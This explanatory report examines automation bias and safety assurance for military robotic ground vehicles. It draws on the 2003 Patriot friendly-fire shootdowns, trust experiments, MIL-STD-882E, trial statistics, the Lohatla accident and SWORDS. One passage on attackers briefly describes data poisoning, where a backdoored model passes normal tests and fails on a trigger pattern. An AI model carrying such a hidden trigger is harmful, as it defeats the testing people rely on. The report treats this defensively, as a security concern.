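Patriot is an American system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorize each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, warned against relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. The Army was pleased with Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War and relied on the automatic mode anyway.

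In the early hours of March 23, 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. A symbol on a Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew launched a missile, which killed both airmen.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) shows how the premises held up:

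- **Time.** The crew had about a minute to decide, far longer than a tank gunner. Had they waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.
- **Information.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. Nobody had loaded one of the two sets of identification codes. The Tornado could not answer the other because its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the airmen did not know about.
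- **Freedom to disagree.** The crew could have held fire. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms.

The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also very broad, covering types from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew had the authority to decide, but they had almost no evidence that could have led them to a different decision.

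Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready. Some days later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

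There was no ballistic missile. The interceptor searched for one with its own sensor, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot. According to Hawley, the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. A human acted before the shot, as "in the loop" requires, but the officer had not meant to fire. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

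These errors were rare relative to the traffic. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even very rare misidentifications were likely to kill someone. Crews had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, but were using it in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

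Opinions differ on how much automation was to blame. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* judges that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the Tornado's loss, but that other systems might have prevented it had they worked. The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors and concluded that an encrypted reply from the Tornado's transponder would have prevented the attack. Automation was therefore one necessary cause among several. The cases are strong evidence that people with authority and a full minute to decide can pass on a machine's error, but they do not show how often this happens. Unlike the Patriot crews, a tank crew can also often see its target.

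### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Experiments can measure how often people follow a machine's advice, though under much milder conditions than combat. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a test of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, using three features such as the shape of its wing tips. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

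Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

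About half of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to doubt themselves. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got every round wrong. Being good at the task therefore seems to protect somewhat against automation bias.

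In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful viewer could check the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. The estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

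The true rates are probably somewhat higher. Judging by the number of rounds, this analysis seems to include some in which the AI repeated the participant's own mistake, so there was no different answer to switch to. If first answers were as accurate as during practice (77 per cent for cadets, 52 per cent for civilians), cadets followed about 11 per cent of the wrong advice that contradicted their first answers, and civilians about 35 per cent. The cadets' rate is close to the optimistic 10 per cent in the example above.

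This is encouraging evidence about future officers, but real crews may do worse. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas ATLAS first shows the soldier what the software has picked out. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make significantly more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Nobody in the experiment was tired or in danger. The experiment also could not measure whether people overlook what a machine fails to flag.

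It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI and had military training, but they took the survey three years after the civilians. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

### Rejecting good advice

The same study reports that under-trust was far more common than automation bias. Cadets reportedly rejected correct advice 229 times and followed wrong advice only 20 times, out of 516 rounds in which the AI supposedly contradicted them. But they had only about 519 easier rounds with AI advice, and the AI would agree with them in about half of those by chance. Most of the 229 "rejections" may therefore be rounds in which a cadet was right, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept the answer. The study is much better evidence on automation bias than on under-trust.

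Trusting a machine too little can also be deadly. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. A general instruction to be more sceptical of machines would have helped the Patriot crews, who trusted their system too much, but not the crew of the Vincennes.

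Frequent false alerts also encourage people to trust a system too little, as when analysts in Somalia stopped using Maven's early algorithms. A soldier who has dismissed 30 alerts about harmless rocks is likely to dismiss the next one quickly too. Hawley adds that operators who insist on checking everything can fall behind when many missiles arrive at once. A vehicle crew facing a swarm of drones would have the same problem.

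### Boredom and lost skill

After the Patriot shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very bad at this. Long periods without a fault make them check less, and when something goes wrong they need time to work out what is happening before they can intervene.

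Better software can make this worse by giving soldiers less practice at catching its errors. A soldier who reviews 20 recommendations a day will see about one error a day if the machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time. At 0.1 per cent, the soldier will see about one every 50 days, and may go through a whole exercise without having to overrule the machine. Soldiers who rarely search for targets or identify them unaided can also lose those skills, as pilots do when they rely too much on automatic flight controls. Simulators can insert extra errors, but Hawley warns that the extreme situations in which human judgement matters most are hard to simulate.

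The Army's published tests of ATLAS with soldiers do not show how serious these problems would be in a tank. In 2020 the Army mainly asked soldiers what they thought of the controls. Laboratory sessions at Fort Belvoir in 2021 included scored tasks, but Snyder reports that the psychologists limited the number of images so that tiredness would not lower the scores. This makes sense for comparing sensors, but it means the sessions did not measure how a crew would perform after a night on watch.

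The Army has not published how often soldiers approved a false detection or overlooked a target that ATLAS missed. The return function that engineers added probably helps with missed targets, because soldiers can more easily resume their own search.

### Does it help to show confidence or reasons?

If soldiers sometimes trust machines too much and sometimes too little, an obvious remedy is to show them the machine's confidence level. Gardony and colleagues tested this in their virtual street. In every round, a box marked the approaching figure. In some rounds, a threat estimate also appeared above the box, either as a bar or as a row of ten dots. Eight filled dots meant that the software estimated about an 80 per cent chance that the figure was an enemy. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure came closer.

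The researchers expected the estimates to reduce errors. In the 29 soldiers whose results they analysed, they found little evidence of any overall effect. The estimates did seem to change which mistakes the soldiers made about distant figures in clear uniforms:

| Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box only | 18% | 38% |
| Box and ten dots | 33% | 37% |

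With the box alone, soldiers were careful about calling someone an enemy. That caution largely disappeared with the dots, and a wrong "enemy" answer is the mistake that gets a friend shot. The bar also reportedly removed the soldiers' caution, although the percentages in the first column are imprecise (plausible ranges of 6 to 34 per cent and 20 to 47 per cent). When the human figures started closer, soldiers stayed cautious with every display.

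Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trust the software more when they cannot see well. That is reasonable if the software is more accurate than they are in those conditions. In this experiment, however, its estimate was least accurate at long range, and soldiers who answered within a few seconds often had to use it at that range.

A machine's reputation can also mislead. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still in testing. The researchers had made both advisers wrong equally often, so the description did not help the cadets find the right answer. Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of well-judged trust, but relying on such descriptions is a good habit only if armies describe their systems honestly, including the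 conditions in which they have not tested them.

The evidence for having a machine explain its advice is mixed. Kahn and colleagues summarize earlier research as showing that the best designs make users think critically and check the advice independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A tank crew has no time to read a paragraph, so a soldier would have to be able to check a reason at a glance for it to be useful. For example, the screen could highlight the part of the image that most influenced the label, and the soldier could see whether it was a gun barrel or a branch.

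### Fewer people to check the machine

In an ordinary Abrams, the gunner proposes a target and the commander looks at it too. Suppose a machine labels targets for them and is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If one person checked the labels and missed 10 per cent of the errors, 0.5 per cent of cases would end in an error. If two people checked independently and each missed 10 per cent, together they would miss 1 per cent of the errors, and 0.05 per cent of cases would end in one. The second check helps less if both people see the machine's label before they look at the target.

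A two-person crew loses its second check whenever one member has to concentrate on driving, and the other may also be commanding or operating a robot. The US Army has studied such combined jobs. Chen and Terrence simulated one in which the same person worked as gunner and robot operator while an unreliable aid gave visual and touch signals about possible targets.

False alerts interrupt a busy soldier's other work, and the soldier may start to ignore them. If the aid misses targets, the soldier has to keep searching, which loses much of the time the aid was supposed to save. A soldier who can spare 20 seconds a minute for checking, and receives four alerts in that minute, has five seconds for each. With ten alerts, the soldier would have two seconds for each, even if no rule or screen set a time limit.

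### Remedies with measured support

The most direct evidence supports making identification aids more reliable and giving soldiers a better view. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports live-fire trials in which 12 military police soldiers shot at friendly and enemy targets while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. An identification aid on their rifles was either always right or right 60 per cent of the time. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability significantly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot. Neither had a significant effect on how many enemy targets they missed, and using the aid did not slow them down in practice. The sample was small, but live-fire trials are more realistic than a survey.

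The evidence that education about AI helps is weaker. Among Horowitz and Kahn's participants who had done badly during practice, the share of answer changes that were correct rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. This is a correlation, and people who know more about AI may differ in other ways. Together with the cadets' results, it makes training reasonable, but it does not show which lessons work.

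The Army's reforms to Patriot show the limits of modest changes. The Army added oversight of launch decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training much, and it kept moving people to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley reported that, as of 2017, similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. He recommends replacing rote drills with hard, unfamiliar cases and having crews build trust in the system separately for each kind of situation. His advice draws on experience, but *Patriot Wars* includes no trial comparing crews trained in the two ways.

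A simpler option is to have soldiers classify an object before they see the machine's label. Participants in the aircraft experiments did this, which may partly explain why the cadets followed so little wrong advice. But no participants saw the advice first, so the experiments cannot show how much the order matters. Classifying first would add a second or two per target, the same amount of time that Army trainers want crews to save. It would be easy to test on ATLAS, because the software could show some pictures with labels and some without.

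### The case for good aids

Supporters of these aids can point out that soldiers without them also kill the wrong people. By some estimates, friendly fire causes up to 20 per cent of all wartime casualties, according to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*. The Defense Science Board also judged eight of Patriot's nine missile engagements in Iraq successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles Patriot engaged caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. People could not have managed these engagements by hand, because the calculations are too complex and the time too short.

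The formula from the start of this section supports the same argument. In the comparison with Maven, soldiers identified 84 per cent of tanks correctly, so they were wrong 16 per cent of the time. If a machine were wrong 5 per cent of the time, even a soldier who accepted 60 per cent of its errors and rejected 5 per cent of its correct advice would be wrong only 7.75 per cent of the time. The soldier would be a poor safeguard against the machine's errors, but the two together would make about half as many mistakes as the soldier alone.

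The advantage disappears if the machine gets worse and the soldier does not notice. Maven's accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. A soldier who still accepted 60 per cent of its errors and rejected 5 per cent of its correct advice would then be wrong in about 43 per cent of cases, far more often than one who switched the aid off.

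## How can such a vehicle be shown to be safe enough to field?

Soldiers do not reliably catch a machine's mistakes, so an army needs evidence that the vehicle itself is safe before giving it to a unit. Combat vehicles are meant to harm the enemy, so "safe" here means the risk to everyone else is low enough for a responsible official to accept.

| Who could be hurt | Typical hazards |
|---|---|
| Soldiers on foot nearby | The vehicle drives over someone lying in grass, or the gun moves while someone is loading it |
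| Crew and passengers | Rollover, collision, injury from the autoloader |
| Friendly units | Wrong identification, a shot in an unsafe direction |
| Civilians | Collision on a road, wrong identification, harm to bystanders from a shot at a real target |

Soldiers on foot are at risk even from an unarmed vehicle. They can shout at a human driver or bang on the hull, but software may not respond to either.

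### From hazard to accepted risk

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) describes the method the US armed forces share for managing such risks. Engineers write down their approach, find the hazards, rate the risk of each, choose safeguards, put them in place and check that they work. An official then formally accepts the remaining risk, and the programme office keeps the record up to date for as long as the system exists.

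Each hazard's rating combines severity with likelihood. A hazard is "catastrophic" if it could kill someone, cause permanent total disability or cost at least $10 million. It is "critical" if it could cause permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital, "marginal" if it could cause someone to miss a day's work, and "negligible" below that. Likelihood runs from "frequent" to "improbable" over the life of one vehicle.

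| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that could kill is rated at least "medium" risk unless engineers remove it, so someone must accept any risk that remains. A representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a "serious" or "high" risk.

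"Improbable" generally means a chance of less than one in a million. According to an NDIA conference presentation, a committee took this number from munitions, where it seemed out of reach. It is a convention and was not derived from the number of accidents an army could tolerate.

### A robot among soldiers at night

Suppose a 10-ton tracked supply robot drives itself at night into a platoon's position, where some soldiers are walking around and others are asleep on the ground. Engineers first define its operating conditions, which might be dry ground, gentle slopes, no civilians and a top speed of 3 m/s (about 11 km/h).

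Safety engineers look for ways the robot could hit someone. Driving software such as X-Racer removes lidar reflections that look like dust and estimates where the ground lies beneath plants. Either step could make the software miss a soldier lying in long grass. A tracked vehicle that turns on the spot also swings its rear sideways, perhaps into an area its sensors do not cover. A remote operator might start the vehicle while a mechanic is reaching under it.

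Any of these could kill, so the severity is catastrophic. If the engineers expect it to happen at some point in a vehicle's life, the likelihood is "occasional" and the risk is high. They then consider safeguards in the standard's order, from most to least effective:

1. Remove the hazard. The robot could stop at a drop-off point outside the position, and soldiers could carry the supplies in.
2. Change the design to reduce the risk. With a half-second delay on firm ground, the robot needs about 2.6 metres to stop from 3 m/s, but only about 0.6 metres from 1 m/s.
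3. Add a safety device, such as a separate short-range sensor that applies the brakes.
4. Add warnings. Flashing lights and a reversing alarm work on a building site, but near the front they could give away the platoon's position.
5. Rely on procedures and training, such as marked sleeping areas or a soldier who walks ahead of the robot.

The Department of Defense advises against relying on procedures and training alone when a hazard could kill. A supervisor with a stop button is a weak safeguard at short range, because a robot moving at 3 m/s travels about 7 metres before it stops if the supervisor takes two seconds to react.

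To check the safeguards, testers could send the robot towards heated dummies that stand, move or lie in grass. If the results support rating the likelihood of an accident as "remote", the risk falls from high to serious, and an official must decide whether delivering the supplies is worth that risk.

### The safety case

A safety case brings this work together as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the supply robot, the main claim might be that it can drive among soldiers at night, at up to 3 m/s, in the stated conditions. That claim depends on several others:

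- The driving software detects people and stops for them.
- If it misses someone, the separate sensor stops the robot.
- No other fault can make the robot move.
- Units will use it only in the stated conditions.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge each one separately. The fourth may be the weakest, because a platoon short of ammunition will probably use the robot in the rain.

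A safety case can be persuasive but wrong. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes discussions with people who might use such cases to certify machines. One problem was finding objective criteria, since different auditors should ideally reach the same verdict on the same case. Auditors also need to be highly expert in both safety and data science.

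### Why learned software strains the method

With ordinary software, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until they can match each to a piece of code. With machine learning, they often cannot trace requirements this way at the most detailed level, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Engineers use learned models partly because nobody can write a complete specification of such things as how a person looks at night from every angle.

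Failures also depend on data. Target-recognition software that is over 95 per cent accurate in familiar conditions can be less than a third accurate in new ones, and inspecting its code does not show where accuracy will drop. JSP 936 therefore requires developers to include data failures in their hazard analysis. They must also keep separate data for training, testing and independent checks, and demonstrate that the system behaves safely outside its approved conditions.

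The American safety standard, written with conventional software in mind, treats software differently from hardware. According to the Department of Defense, engineers cannot estimate the probability of a software failure from historical data, so they decide how thoroughly to check software based on the severity of the hazard and how much control the software has. If software can kill by acting on its own, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code. Reading the code reveals little about how a neural network will behave, because its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers.

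The required checks are one level less strict if a person must complete the command, for example by pulling a trigger, and the system has independent safeguards. But a soldier who relies on the software's picture and label is not a very independent safeguard. An army that claims the less strict level should have to show how often its soldiers reject wrong advice.

Frequent updates also make it harder to show that a vehicle is safe. Retraining may take only a day, as DARPA reports for RACER, but JSP 936 then requires tests of both new and existing behaviour, because a model can lose old abilities while learning new ones.

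### How many trials are enough?

If a vehicle has a probability p of failing in each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p after such a record is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. It is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table assumes that each trial takes two minutes and that the robot meets one person or dummy per trial.

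| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 1 hour |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 100,000 hours |

To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters may be too high. A robot that meets soldiers 1,000 times in its life would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure. NDIA's presentation describes an earlier version of the standard, in which "remote" meant less than 1 in 1,000 for each item. To meet that level, the robot would need a failure rate below one in a million per encounter. Showing this by testing alone would take three million trials without a failure, or 1,000 nights with ten robots running ten hours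 a night.

The trials must also resemble real use. Driving past the same dummy on the same dry field thirty thousand times shows little about how safely the vehicle would drive in a muddy wood. If dust affects safety, the army needs enough trials in dust to support a separate bound on the failure rate in those conditions.

Testing of a retrained model may have to start again from zero. Engineers can save some work by running recorded sensor data from old trials through the new model to see whether it still detects everyone. This is less useful for testing driving, because a vehicle that steers differently would have recorded different data. If developers repeatedly adjust a model until it passes the same recordings, those recordings are no longer an independent test, and the 3/n rule is no longer valid for them.

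### What simulation can add

Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical. Majhor and Bos ran their 30,000 simulated trips over 15 missions on three computer-generated landscapes, with 20 different settings for the path planner. In field tests of three of those settings, the differences in performance closely matched those in simulation. They conclude that a smaller set of field trials, used to check the simulation, could replace an extensive field campaign.

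This is good evidence for using simulation to tune a planner and find its failures, but much weaker evidence about rare accidents. The 30 field trips, all without failure, were too few to confirm even the 2 per cent failure rate found in simulation. The researchers also tried to remove positioning errors from both the simulated and field tests, although such errors could cause accidents in service.

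A simulation contains only the hazards its designers thought to include. If its artificial grass never hides a person, even a million runs will not show whether the vehicle can detect someone hidden in grass. Learned software may also respond to details of an artificial image that people do not notice, so the UK Ministry of Defence calls for careful checks of synthetic data from the AI's point of view. Developers must also analyse any differences between the test environment and the real one.

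### Monitors, stop controls and separate computers

A runtime monitor is a separate, usually simpler program that watches the vehicle in use and slows or stops it if something is wrong. It might check whether dust has blocked a sensor, whether the slope is within the approved limit, or whether anything solid is inside the stopping distance. JSP 936 requires monitoring of the AI's performance and its surroundings, at a rate that suits the context.

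Independent safety layers reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the driving software misses a person once in 1,000 encounters, and a separate stop sensor fails in one of every 100 of those cases. The combined failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and showing this by testing the whole vehicle would take 300,000 trials without a failure. Testing the layers separately takes about 3,000 trials for the driving software and 300 for the stop sensor. But testers must run those 300 trials in situations where the driving software has missed someone. Otherwise they could overlook conditions that make both layers fail at once, such as dust.

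A simple monitor may also be too cautious. If it brakes for anything that reflects a laser, it will stop for tall grass, and soldiers under fire will want to switch it off.

Stop controls involve a similar choice. Jamming can block a stop command sent by radio. Designers can instead make the vehicle move only while it receives a continuous "safe to move" signal, so that jamming makes it stop. This protects soldiers nearby but lets the enemy halt the vehicle. An army could require the signal inside a friendly position and let the vehicle continue without it elsewhere.

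Keeping the driving and weapon software on separate computers stops a fault in one from spreading directly to the other. A physical switch that cuts power to the firing circuit would work even if both computers failed. Separation also limits retesting, because the driving software can be changed without affecting the weapon. The two computers may still share sensors, power or a data link, so engineers have to check each of these connections.

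### Attackers change the calculation

The 3/n rule applies only when failures happen by chance. An attacker can search for the one situation in 30,000 that makes a vehicle fail and then create it repeatedly, so a long record of trials without a failure is weak evidence that the vehicle will withstand deliberate attack.

A UK Ministry of Defence directive requires security reviews to cover ordinary intrusions, misleading inputs that make an AI give a wrong answer, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data. A poisoned model could pass every normal test and fail only when its input contains a particular pattern. The directive also warns that building a secure system may no longer be enough, and that the system may need to monitor and defend itself.

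Safety and security can conflict. A fast update system lets engineers fix a weakness quickly, but anyone who takes it over could reach every vehicle at once. A remote stop command protects soldiers, but an enemy who learned to send it could disable a whole unit. An army therefore needs to test the stop and update systems against attackers as well as accidental faults.

### The gun accident at Lohatla

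On October 12, 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 at the Lohatla training centre. *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the defence minister's statement to parliament, describes eight twin-barrelled 35 mm guns in a row, 20 metres apart. The gun on the far right stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung left and fired 15 to 20 rounds along the line in under a second.

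*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that an army inquiry and a police investigation both blamed a mechanical fault. A connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. The guns were in manual mode that day. Some people had quickly suspected the software. Richard Young, a defence technology executive, told ITWeb he had heard that the manufacturer had warned against fully automatic control of this gun, and he wanted investigators to examine its software.

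The inquiry also found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota* that a pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The inquiry recommended a redesign and new operational tests before the army accepted the guns again.

The accident is therefore poor evidence about the dangers of autonomous weapons, but it is relevant to any powered gun. Young said that end-stops, physical blocks that keep a gun within a safe arc, were apparently missing. They would have limited the swing whether a pin or the software caused it. In the gun's electric mode, a computer set the safe limits, so a fault in that computer could have removed the protection when it was most needed.

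The case also shows that a clean record can mislead. Two days earlier, another battery had fired at least 4,000 rounds from eight guns without an accident. If each round were an independent trial, that record would put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,300. But parts wear out and repairs change a gun, so the earlier rounds were weak evidence that this gun was safe.

Better reporting might have revealed the weak pins. A law firm's article, *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, describes a proposed US programme to collect reports of AI failures that cause harm or foreseeably could. The programme would help when a fault in one unit's robots also threatened another unit's, but it does not seem to cover purely mechanical faults like the one at Lohatla.

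### What happened to SWORDS in Iraq?

In 2007 the US Army sent three small tracked robots called SWORDS to Iraq, each with a machine gun that a soldier aimed and fired by remote control. In a popular version of the story, such as The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008), the robots turned their guns on American soldiers and the Army withdrew them.

Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) corrects at least one important error in that version. It reports that Kevin Fahey, the Army official whose remarks started the story, said the robots were still deployed. The manufacturer said there had been three uncommanded movements, all before the robots passed a safety certification in 2006. The causes were a loose wire, a broken solder joint, and a motor that overheated after two and a half hours on a 45-degree slope. Engineers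 added spare wiring and double soldering to fix the first two.

Other accounts differ about what moved. Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* quotes Fahey as saying that the turret had moved without a command but the gun had never fired by itself. A later Magnuson column, *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, describes the whole vehicle moving at a demonstration shortly before deployment. If that is right, the problem may have persisted after the certification. According to Shay's *Pandora's Box* (2010), the Army never stated publicly what had happened, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

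The accounts agree more on the result. Commanders kept the robots in fixed positions behind sandbags, and the Army never built the 80 more it had planned. No source here shows that a SWORDS fired without a command. Fahey said "everybody lost confidence in it", so movement faults that hurt nobody were enough to end the robots' usefulness as mobile weapons.

### Which rules apply now?

The American, British and civilian rules overlap, but each has a gap when applied to combat robots.

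| | MIL-STD-882E | JSP 936 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | US defence systems | UK defence projects that include AI | Products that operate without human supervision |
| Main approach | Rate, reduce and formally accept each risk | Add evidence about AI to existing safety and legal processes | Build a safety case |
| Main gap | Little detail on specific safeguards | Many supporting tools were unfinished in 2024 | Written mainly around road vehicles |

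The American standard has changed since 2012. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a September 2023 amendment added measures on civilian harm. A Pentagon working group had also found 62 gaps and was considering whether to revise, replace or cancel the standard. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes organising evidence for US defence AI around explicit claims, which would bring American practice closer to a safety case.

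UK Defence Journal reports that each major defence organisation in Britain has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. The Defence AI Centre also published a handbook for practitioners in 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. These steps fill some of the gaps in JSP 936, but proving that a model works in fog is harder.

UL 4600 is a civilian standard that does not bind armies, but its approach suits vehicles with nobody aboard. Its third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The first edition used light road vehicles as its main example, but UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) says many of the standard's questions are expected to apply to other ground vehicles. An army would have to add its own questions about weapons, jamming and sleeping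 soldiers.

### Cuts to US testing staff

Independent testing is another check, besides following a standard. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered large cuts to the office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) argues that redundant work was slowing the delivery of good weapons to soldiers. Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office (2)* (2025).

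The cuts reduced the office's authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and the number of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the U.S. Senate (2026). That raises the number of programmes per civilian post from about two to nearly six. The members oppose the cuts, but their figures come from government auditors.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff said they now had more programmes, some outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons with undocumented faults reaching soldiers. The changes affected their jobs, so they are not neutral, but the numbers make their account credible.

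The staff also feared that the armed services could avoid some tests by using a faster route for buying prototypes. According to the letter, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026. This gap could especially affect ground robots, which often begin as quick prototypes. By the end of July, the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its website, leaving outsiders with less to check.

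### Does war justify a lower bar?

Testing takes time, and soldiers die while they wait for equipment that could protect them. Suppose that on each supply trip, a human driver has a 1 in 200 chance of being killed, and a robot has a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing someone nearby. Over 1,000 trips, the army would expect five deaths with human drivers and 0.2 with robots. Holding the robots back until their risk fell to one in a million would lead to more deaths. Ukraine's experience makes this argument persuasive, at least for supply and evacuation.

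But the argument depends on knowing the robot's death rate. If it were really 1 in 50 trips, the army would expect 20 deaths instead of five. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 200, testers need about 600 trips without a death. Wartime need can therefore justify cutting the trials from 30,000 to 600, but not skipping them. Ukrainian units log about 1,000 successful robot missions a day, mostly under remote control, so a busy army could collect that much evidence quickly if it also recorded failures and injuries.

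Rushing development may not produce a useful weapon any sooner. The Army developed the SWORDS armed robot in response to an urgent request, which Magnuson reports Fahey as saying had sped up the work "without the benefit of thorough engineering". The robots reached Iraq but stayed behind sandbags. Fahey also warned that one serious accident could delay armed ground robots by 10 to 20 years.

The balance also changes when the risk shifts from soldiers to other people. A supply robot on an empty track mainly reduces the risk to soldiers. An armed robot in a town may protect its own side by putting civilians at greater risk, and they have no representative to agree to it. The case for a lower bar is therefore strongest for slow, unarmed vehicles on routes without civilians. MIL-STD-882E already allows an official to accept a high risk with the users' agreement, so an army that needs such a vehicle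 quickly can field it without claiming that it has passed tests it has not taken.

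## Who answers for its actions, and what do law and policy require?

An official can accept a vehicle's remaining risk, but that does not settle who is responsible when the vehicle helps kill the wrong person. The law of war places duties on people and states, not machines, so a gunner cannot hand those duties to a threat-ranking program.

### What the law requires of every attack

Most of the rules appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but they accept its central rules as customary law, which binds every state.

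Distinction means that soldiers may attack only enemy fighters, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. To meet these two duties, people who plan or decide on an attack must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected.

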